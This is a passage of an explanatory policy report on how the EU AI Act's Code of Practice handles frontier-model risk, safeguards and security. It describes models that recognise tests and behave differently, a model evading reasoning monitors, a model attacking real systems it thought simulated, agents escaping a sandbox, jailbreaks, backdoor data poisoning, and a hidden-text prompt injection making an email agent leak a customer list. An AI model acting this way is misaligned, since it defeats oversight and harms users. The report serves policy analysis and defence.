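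Providers also have to judge a model's overall risk, but the Code does not explain how. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies' frameworks mostly consider risks one at a time and often lack a method for combining them. A model could therefore pass by being just below each limit for cyber offence, biological weapons and loss of control, even though the chance of harm from at least one of these is higher than the chance from any single one.

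### How company practice compares with the Code

When the Code appeared in July 2025, CSET judged it far more demanding than companies' existing practices. According to the assessments CSET reviewed, almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk. Fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism, and those tests seemed to have weak validity.

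Practice has improved in some respects since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on cyber capabilities, threat modelling, safeguards and the company's internal use of the model, all of which providers should cover under the Code. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published nine months after CSET's analysis, describes reliance on capability thresholds as the best current practice among companies. A company can use such a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to determine how much risk remains once they are in place.

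Some of the gap exists because evaluation methods are still immature. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe safety benchmarks as still in development. They recommend saving the most rigorous and expensive tests for models that need them, and want policymakers to encourage the creation of standard tests. Until standard tests exist, the Code's requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluation may only mean that a provider must use the best of several immature methods.

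The AI Office can now compare providers' practices with the Code more closely than outsiders can. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55 in those first requests, on 24 August 2026.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to real use if the model notices the test and changes its behaviour. Researchers call the ability to notice a test "evaluation awareness". OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

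Tests can understate or overstate a model's risk. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Claude Mythos 5 seemed to behave badly for the second reason when it attacked real systems while repeatedly concluding that they were simulated.

The best evidence that awareness of being evaluated itself changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that a model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being evaluated.

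*SayDo* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous runs in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the other hazardous runs. This comparison is weaker evidence, because an obviously dangerous task may look more like a test and also be easier to refuse. Suspicion did not always prevent unsafe behaviour. In one run, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to an evaluation, but then guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with the pour.

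Other studies found smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing remarks about being tested barely changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models. But it also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learn about evaluations in training, even if they never mention a test. Testers who search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test would miss this effect.

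If a model can tell that it is being tested, a failed attack in a cyber test is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because it may have failed deliberately. A successful attack on a test network still shows the skill, whatever the model believed about the network. Good behaviour in a loss-of-control test is open to the same doubt as a failed attack, so test awareness most weakens the evidence that providers use to argue that a model is safe.

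Under the Code, a provider must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that new developments have seriously weakened its case that the risks are acceptable. Finding that tests poorly predict real behaviour can count as such a development. Tests that resemble ordinary work could provide better evidence. For example, OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour by simulating its use on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Data from real customers could also help, although they arrive only after release. The AI Office discussed such data with the Code's signatories in July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

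### Testing time and release dates

Outside evaluators can have little time to test a model before its release, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates biological risks, received access on 26 October 2026 and received updated release candidates on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio therefore had 15 working days in all, and only six with the updated candidates. That is less than the 20 days considered appropriate for most tests under the Code, though OpenAI's own staff may have had longer.

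Even this short test led to a change in the model. With OpenAI's separate filters turned off, an early version rarely refused requests in SecureBio's benchmark on evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of them. SecureBio's experience assessing GPT-6 Astra probably helped. A team using a new kind of test, or assessing a model with unfamiliar abilities, would need more time.

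The public often learns the results of outside tests after a model is released. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale and about three months after GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI may have seen the findings before they were published.

Evaluators could gain time by starting before a model is finished. The AI Office plans an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders have extended access to a company's internal models, staff and documents, similar to that of employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what evaluators should be allowed to publish and whether they should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. Rotation would protect their independence, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

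## Safeguards against misuse and control over access

If a provider assesses a model's risk as unacceptable, it can add safeguards and assess the model again, as in the hospital example. Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires these safeguards to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". They must keep working when someone tries to defeat them, for instance by jailbreaking the model (prompting it in a way that gets past its safeguards) or fine-tuning it until it stops refusing.

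The provider must also consider how it releases the model. A filter on the provider's servers protects a model that customers use over the internet, but not one they download.

The Code gives examples of safeguards but requires none of them, and it sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. The provider decides what counts as "sufficiently robust" and must describe the limitations of its safeguards in its report to the AI Office.

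### How the main safeguards work

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, so the refusals work wherever the model runs. But the model has to judge a request from the text it receives, and the user may be lying, as the GTG-1002 spies were when they posed as a security firm. Training can also leave gaps, such as the one SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

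Filters, or classifiers, are separate AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs. A provider can tighten them within days without retraining the model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, hands requests that its classifiers flag as risky to another model rather than simply refusing them, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. A filter can still miss a harmful project if each request looks harmless by itself, and a strict filter blocks many legitimate users.

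Providers can monitor accounts for patterns across many conversations. This can reveal a project that the filters missed, but often only after the model has helped. The agents that collected login tokens for ShinyHunters needed less than two days, so a weekly review would have come too late. A banned user can also try to open a new account.

With staged access, the provider first gives the model to a small group of vetted users, then admits more people as it learns how the first group uses the model. This stops outsiders from prompting the model even if every other safeguard fails, but it does not stop a dishonest employee of an approved company or a thief who has stolen an employee's login.

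### How well the safeguards hold

AISI reported in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. But jailbreaking was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Seven hours of expert work will deter most amateurs, but a government or a large criminal group can easily manage it, and whoever finds a jailbreak can share it.

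Providers' own figures can look much better. Johnson reported for CyberScoop in June 2026 that, according to an Anthropic system card, safeguards had cut the success rate in one test to 1 per cent. The safeguards were unspecified, so the figure is hard to interpret. In another test, with no safeguards, Claude Opus produced a full working exploit for the Firefox browser 8.8 per cent of the time and a partial one 68.8 per cent.

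A 1 per cent success rate for attacks is reassuring only if attackers cannot keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker may learn from each failure. But 100 suspicious requests from one account are easy to notice, so account monitoring makes a filter that lets through 1 per cent of attacks much more useful.

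None of the cyber attacks that Anthropic recorded up to August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos models, which is mildly encouraging. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable had been on sale for less than three months and few people had access to Mythos.

A success rate also does not measure how much harm a jailbreak could do. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic proposes a severity scale from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily attackers can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it.

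Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Suppose someone gives a model the source code of an open-source program that hospitals use to share scans and asks it to find a flaw that would let an outsider in. One of the program's developers would want to find the flaw so they could fix it, while a ransomware gang would want to exploit it. Because the code is public, either could send the same request, and the most useful answer would be the same for both.

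Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 sort cyber requests by how much they would help attackers compared with defenders:

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
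| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The request about the hospital software could fall into either of the middle categories, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. Anthropic cannot see the user's intentions, so it classifies the request by difficulty instead. This is a reasonable way to limit uplift, because an attacker gains little from being shown a flaw that any model can find. But it also means the model withholds the flaws that the program's developer is least likely to find without help.

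The filters also block some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms so that the filters miss fewer attacks.

### Vetted access for security professionals

If the text of a request does not reveal who is asking, the provider can vet the user. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses vary with the user's level of access. When a user without special access asked for a working exploit for a published flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. For a vetted defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to attack a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stricter checks,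 also carried out the live attack. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled than the standard model.

Anthropic began more restrictively. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI was opening its programme to a wider range of verified users, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports. By October Anthropic had a tiered programme as well. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these conditions:

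| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None set |

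Individuals may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. Most members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Even the highest tier prohibits extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

These checks would have made the GTG-1002 group's cover story much harder to maintain, because a fake security firm would need a registration number and evidence of its work. The checks do not help if an attacker takes over a real firm's account, so both companies require members with the most permissive access to use phishing-resistant login methods.

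The programmes exclude some honest defenders. An independent researcher cannot join Anthropic's Red Team tier. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, including whether someone could compel the applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. Some of these exclusions make sense for security, but they may leave an applicant without a model that its competitors already have.

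Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier. A European company that wants this access to test a power grid therefore depends on American officials as well as on Anthropic. Some observers also worry about the AI companies' role. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes selective access as "a new power center" in which these companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

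A provider can help more defenders by giving them the model's findings without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a service in which business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. This could help the developer of the hospital program, though an organisation with confidential code may not want to send it to an outside company.

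### How ENISA got access

European institutions spent much of 2026 trying to get access to Mythos. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported in May that leading American banks could use the preview while European banks could not, even though European finance still relies on ageing software. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access.

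Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned that selective distribution created a "bottleneck" that could weaken Europe's control over its own technology. That month 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to have access.

Anthropic had reason to be cautious. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that the company may have wanted to use only the best outside testers and keep the risk of leaks low. He said AISI had a proven record, whereas the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". Part of the delay came after Anthropic offered ENISA access in June, when, according to Agence Europe, the two sides still had to agree on arrangements for "secure access" on the European side.

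OpenAI gave ENISA access to its models faster than Anthropic did. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already given the agency its GPT-5.6-Cyber model. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, and that on 10 September the Commission confirmed the agency was also testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos.

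ENISA received Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration the agency is testing, so it is unclear whether the tests measure the safeguards, with the filters on, or what the model can do with them off.

The access was voluntary. In May, the Commission said it would obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission has not said whether this warning influenced the decision to grant access. Abdullahi (2026) points out in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* that officials can now check some of the companies' claims themselves. But ENISA's tests do not allow European banks to use Mythos on their own software.

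The European Commission is trying to address this second problem through guidance. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that safety can justify restricted access but objects that providers often do not explain how they choose who gets it. The Commission planned to publish a "blueprint" by the end of 2026 with access criteria for public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. The blueprint is also meant to set out what the EU should do if a provider or a foreign government withdraws access. It will not place new obligations on providers, so a company could still refuse access despite the criteria.

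### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards stop working once a provider publishes a model's weights. Filters and account monitoring run on the provider's servers, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them with little computation. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, this takes as much computation as one chip performs in about 13 and a half hours at the speed in the Commission's hardware example.

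A provider can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This safeguard lasts longer than a refusal, because someone who downloads the model has to supply the missing knowledge to undo it. It could work for specialised virology but is less promising for cyber attacks, since AISI found that cyber skill comes largely from general programming ability.

A provider can stage access to a model only until it publishes the weights. One of the Code's examples is to keep the weights private at first, which lets the provider see how people use the model on its servers. If the provider finds misuse, it can postpone or cancel publication.

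A provider that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore assess the model as if most of its safeguards were absent. In the hospital example, monitoring and filters helped bring the online service's risk within the provider's limit, but the provider could not have relied on them if it had published the weights. The Act's open-source exemptions do not change this, because they do not cover Article 55.

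The Commission's strongest remedy is much weaker for open-weight models. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI or Anthropic could comply by switching a model off. The provider of an open-weight model could delete the official download and ask other websites to delete their copies, but private copies would keep working. Criminals would keep using them, although law-abiding companies would probably stop.

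### The case for openness

Open models help defenders too, because they can use them without applying for access or explaining their work, and can search confidential code for flaws on their own computers. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urges organisations to start using the AI they can already get, including open-source models, to find and fix flaws faster. For a small hospital or a volunteer software project, an open model may be the only strong one available without restrictions.

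Open weights also help safety research. Outside researchers can examine and change a model's internal calculations and repeat each other's experiments without asking the developer. The developer of a closed model decides who may study it and can replace the version that researchers studied.

The argument about independence became more urgent in June 2026, when a US government order briefly cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the University of Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never quite felt what it meant to face "the kill switch". According to The Decoder, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin concluded that Europe must develop and run capable models of its own. Those models would not have to be open, but nobody abroad can switch off an open model that a company has already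 downloaded.

These are good reasons to publish most models, but they are weaker for a model that is clearly better at cyber attacks than anything already available for download, because attackers can use it immediately while defenders still have to test and install patches. Releasing a model adds less risk once a comparable one is public. But if every developer excuses its release by pointing to the previous one, open models can become steadily more dangerous without anyone being responsible for the overall increase in risk.

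A European ban on publishing the most capable models would also have limited reach. A developer elsewhere could still publish the weights, and European criminals could download them even if law-abiding defenders did not. The EU would need agreement with the countries where the main open models are developed, above all China.

Closed access gives defenders a head start, which AISI estimated at four to seven months for cyber tasks. ENISA had been testing Mythos 5 for only about two months when Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that AISI found comparable, became available for download. The two models may differ on other tasks. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but a criminal group can rent it.

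Anthropic's filter rule would also have to change as open models improve. It blocks searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so it probably covers fewer flaws now that Kimi K3.1 Pro is available.

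## Protecting the model from theft, tampering and hostile inputs

A thief who copies a model's weights can get around the provider's safeguards as easily as someone who downloads an open-weight model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and repeating the work would also require the data and the algorithms. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

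At least one leading model has already leaked, and RAND considers a second case arguable, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. People with legitimate access seem to have leaked both models.

### The security commitment in the Code

Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* (2024) lists dangers that providers should consider, including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft. It suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own, so most of the practical detail is in Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

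Under Commitment 6, a provider first sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. It then applies the measures in Appendix 4 of the Code, which include these:

| Aim | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Keep track of the weights | A register of every device and place that stores them; alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| Make stolen files unreadable | Encryption in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security |
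| Limit access | Approval for each person and program, checked at least every six months; limits on how fast data can leave |
| Guard against insiders | Background checks; training in how to recognise and report threats |
| Contain the model | Sandboxes that isolate it from other systems |
| Detect tampering | Checks of the training data |
| Test the defences | Simulated attacks; rewards for outsiders who report flaws; a team that responds to alarms |

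Encryption cannot protect the weights while the model is running, because the machine has to decrypt them first. The Code therefore asks, where appropriate, for "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps the weights in a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that today's commercial AI chips do this only partly, and that their makers do not claim to protect them against physical attack.

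Limits on outgoing data work because weights are large. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up about 800 gigabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Copying it through a connection limited to ten kilobytes per second would take two and a half years, yet the same connection could carry about 2,500 tokens of answers every second. But a large service runs on many machines, and a thief who controlled 100 of them could split the copying between them and finish in about nine days. Storing each parameter less precisely would shorten the time further.

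The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models, which might copy their own weights or sabotage the company's work. Sandboxes are the main defence, but they can fail, as they did in 2026 when OpenAI agents reached the internet through a package server.

A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable. It needs outside security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, and the provider makes that judgement first. This reliance on the provider's own judgement is a serious weakness. RAND studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors and identified verification as one of four elements critical to making companies comply. The AI Office receives the provider's description of its defences and any available outside review, but a description is poor evidence that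 the defences work.

### The attacker that the Code describes

Every Security Goal must cover "non-state external threats". The Code defines these as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Such attackers already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the target.

This closely matches the third of five attackers in RAND's report. RAND defines a security level for each, according to what a company needs to stop that attacker:

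| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Eight of them are probably infeasible for RAND's three least capable categories of attacker but feasible for a state. A company that prepares only for the team of ten professionals described in the Code of Practice could remain vulnerable to all eight.

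The Code covers state attackers only indirectly. A Security Goal must also cover "other expected threat actors" and take account of what the model can do. The provider of the world's most capable model for cyber attacks could hardly argue that it does not expect foreign intelligence services to want it. But the Code does not describe a state attacker or list measures for stopping one. It calls for the provider to report how far its defences align with relevant guidance, and gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance.

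Requiring SL5 now would not be realistic. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force, with participants from AI companies and government, that wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Their draft puts the weights on a network with no outside connection, which might suit a model that does research inside the company but not one that customers use over the internet. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help. It also postpones measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, which the Code already addresses.

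SL4 would be a more plausible next step for models with the most dangerous abilities, though regulators would struggle to define it precisely. RAND's experts mostly agreed on what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about what states can do. Public cases do little to resolve this. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

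Companies already have a commercial reason to protect their model weights, but Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not be enough. A provider loses revenue if its model is stolen, but if the thief uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital may lose far more, and the provider has little reason to pay to prevent that loss.

### Why weaker models are exempt

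Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing it, since a better model is available without the risk. RAND similarly says that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public.

The exemption covers more providers as open-weight models improve. Since Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, any provider whose model is weaker than Kimi can use the exemption.

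The exemption for weaker models makes sense for protection against theft, but it is too broad. The Code does not specify which capabilities to compare, so a provider might exempt a model that is weaker in general but unusually good at virology. The exemption also removes the whole commitment, including sandboxes and checks for tampering. Someone who tampers with a model usually wants to harm the people who use it, so a weak model with millions of users is still a good target.

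Article 55(1)(d) itself contains no such exemption. A provider that uses the exemption is relying on the Code's interpretation of "adequate", which a court could reject.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Four former employees of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting department, had founded the company months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers.

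Cathedral's 12-hour figure excludes the days its researchers first spent failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to Anthropic's account in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The researchers then turned to other companies' commercial software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. The agents used it to reach salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, human resources and IT systems, but said the agents had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its weights.

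Both companies have an interest in how the story is told, because Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and not disclosing everything it did. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. He concluded that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, although every company finds this difficult.

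If Anthropic's account is right, the intrusion probably did not breach Article 55(1)(d), which covers the model and its infrastructure but not payroll systems. Some of the Code's measures worked. Cathedral took part in the kind of programme that Appendix 4 recommends, and Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed the fix.

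The route is more worrying, because Appendix 4 contains no specific measure on suppliers, although RAND's list of attacks includes a company's vendors and the services it uses. A similar case had already been reported that April, when The AI Report described an investigation by Anthropic into unauthorised access to Mythos through a supplier's systems.

A provider could therefore apply every listed measure and still be open to an attack like Cathedral's. The provider would still have to meet its Security Goal, so the duty should at least require Anthropic to show that an intruder could not get from its sales software to the model weights. Separate accounts and networks would help, and so would protecting salary data, which a spy could use to choose whom to bribe.

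The messages about advanced models raise the separate problem of leaked know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that a developer's know-how is scattered across code, documents and conversations, and that some of it can leak through a brief chat or a glimpse of a screen. Recital 115 mentions algorithms, but most of Appendix 4's specific protections are for weights. In September, a team called Hacktron, using Claude, reached OpenAI's internal code repository before reporting the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports that this took less than 72 hours.

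These cases also make the Code's description of an attacker look dated. It was written in 2025, when people did most of the work in an attack, and describes ten professionals with €1 million. This could refer to the skill such a team had then, which far more criminals now have, or to whatever ten people can do with that money today. Under the second reading, the attacker becomes stronger with each new model, so providers have to keep improving their defences. That reading is better for security and fits the requirement to consider the model's "current and expected capabilities".

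### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also change a model without breaking in. In data poisoning, the attacker plants text where a developer is likely to collect it, so that the model learns something harmful. Developers gather much of their training data from public websites, which anyone can create.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) tested how much planted text it takes to poison a model. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training data that taught them to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make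 large models harder to poison.

The experiment used a fairly harmless behaviour and models much smaller than today's best, so it does not prove that 250 web pages could make a leading model write insecure software, but it does show that size alone is a poor defence. Appendix 4 requires providers to check their training data for signs of tampering, but Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of hostile content an open research problem. In the meantime, their draft would have developers quarantine outside data until software and people have checked it, though people could read only a small fraction of the text that a large model trains on.

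### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, a way to make smaller models (see the section on classification), can also be an attack. A competitor sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The competitor doesn't need the original model's weights, so protecting them with encryption and access controls doesn't prevent this.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A busy paying customer could easily reach that number, so a provider has to look for patterns across many accounts.

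Anthropic's figures do not show how much these companies' models improved as a result. Moonshot later released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it might have built an equally good model without Claude's answers. The main security concern is that the copy may acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. Providers can limit each account's use, verify customers and hide the model's written reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached an answer.

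### Hostile instructions in documents and web pages

An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the developer's systems or training data. Suppose an office worker asks an email agent to summarise the day's invoices. One invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the customer list to an outside address. The worker cannot see the instruction, but the agent reads it with the rest of the invoice.

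The attack works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of the invoice as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but nothing in the design guarantees that they will. An attacker who succeeds can use whatever access the user has given the agent.

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An attacker could make Copilot leak internal data by sending an employee an ordinary-looking email, even if the employee never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

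General defences have done badly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

A safer approach is to limit what a deceived agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison argued in 2025 that the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. The email agent has all three. If the worker had to approve everything it sent, the hidden text would probably fail, but the agent would also save less time.

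### Which law covers which weakness

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires cybersecurity protection for systemic-risk models. Article 15 sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Providers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter how they behave and, where appropriate, address attacks including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

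The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks, take care when they use other companies' components and supply security updates. A high-risk AI system that the Cyber Resilience Act also covers can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act.

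| Weakness | Article 55(1)(d) and Appendix 4 | Article 15 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Detailed measures | Attacks on confidentiality | General product security |
| Data poisoning | Checks for tampering | Named | General product security |
| Distillation | No specific measure | Possibly, as an attack on confidentiality | Unlikely |
| Prompt injection | No specific measure | Covered in general terms | General product security |
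| Main rules apply from | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 | December 2027 |

(Manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting under the Cyber Resilience Act since September 2026.)

The email agent shows where these laws leave gaps. Sorting invoices is not a high-risk use, so Article 15 does not apply. If the agent runs only as a website, it is generally outside the Cyber Resilience Act too. Article 55 applies only if the agent uses a systemic-risk model, and even then the loss of one company's customer list is very unlikely to count as a systemic risk. Data-protection law still requires the companies involved to keep personal data secure, and the EU's NIS2 directive sets general security duties for many larger cloud companies, but neither contains specific rules on prompt injection.

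The AI Act similarly places no cybersecurity duty on a company as the provider of a poisoned model below the compute threshold, such as an open-weight model that has learned a hidden behaviour from planted documents. A start-up that used such a model in a recruitment tool would have to deal with the hidden behaviour under Article 15, even though it never saw the training data.

By contrast, the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as risks that set AI apart from other software. The EU could add prompt injection to Appendix 4 when it next revises its own Code, but the change would apply only to providers of systemic-risk models. A start-up that builds an agent decides which files the agent can open and whether it can send email, and for most such products no AI-specific rule requires the start-up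 to restrict either.

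## Incident reports, investigations and fines

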